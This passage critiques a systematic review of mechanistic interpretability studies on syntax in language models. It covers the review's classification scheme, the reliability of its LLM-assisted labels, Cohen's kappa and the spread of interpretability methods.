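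Graichen and colleagues also narrowed the mechanistic class by putting studies that only use probes in a separate class. Bereska and Gavves count probing as mechanistic, so their scheme would put more than 140 articles in the mechanistic class. Even within the 140, probing and behavioural tests are the two most common techniques, so the three classes overlap heavily in practice.

Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of studies on syntax use interventions, and they call for more. Their review covers only syntax, and much of it concerns BERT and similar models, so the share may be different in research on circuits or safety.

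The reliability of the labels is uncertain, because Graichen and colleagues did not measure agreement between annotators. They assigned 28 of their 33 variables by hand. For the other five, including the name of the method, they used Google's NotebookLM and ChatGPT to extract and summarise information, then decided the final labels themselves. In one check, they used ChatGPT to rate how well the summaries matched their own notes on 91 papers, and the median rating was 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because they had also used ChatGPT to help write the summaries, and the check covered the extracted information rather than the choice of class.

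A proper test would have two people label the same articles independently. Simple agreement would not be enough, because one label is much more common than the others. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of articles on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of the 140 articles "after training" and the rest "during training". If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the articles, or about 115. If they actually agreed on 126 articles, their agreement would be 90%, but kappa would be only 0.44. Locality would be an especially useful dimension to test, because an annotator with the textbook meaning of "local" in mind would label many articles differently.

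The last dimension produced more than 80 specific methods. Graichen and colleagues consider this variety a good sign in a young field, but it prevented them from combining what the mechanistic studies had shown about how models process syntax. With 80 methods and 11 categories of syntactic phenomena, there are 880 possible combinations for only 140 articles. Some articles cover several combinations, but the groups were still too small and too varied to compare.

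They instead recorded whether each study reported evidence of syntactic knowledge, and 79% of the 140 studies clearly did. This result is about whether models have the knowledge, which researchers can also study with probes and behavioural tests. It does not describe the mechanism.

Some of the methods may differ only in name. Bereska and Gavves list causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and causal ablation as forms of activation patching, since all of them involve replacing an internal activation. Graichen and colleagues merged some labels but mostly kept the names used in the original articles. Grouping studies by what the researchers changed and what they measured might leave fewer methods, each with enough studies to compare.
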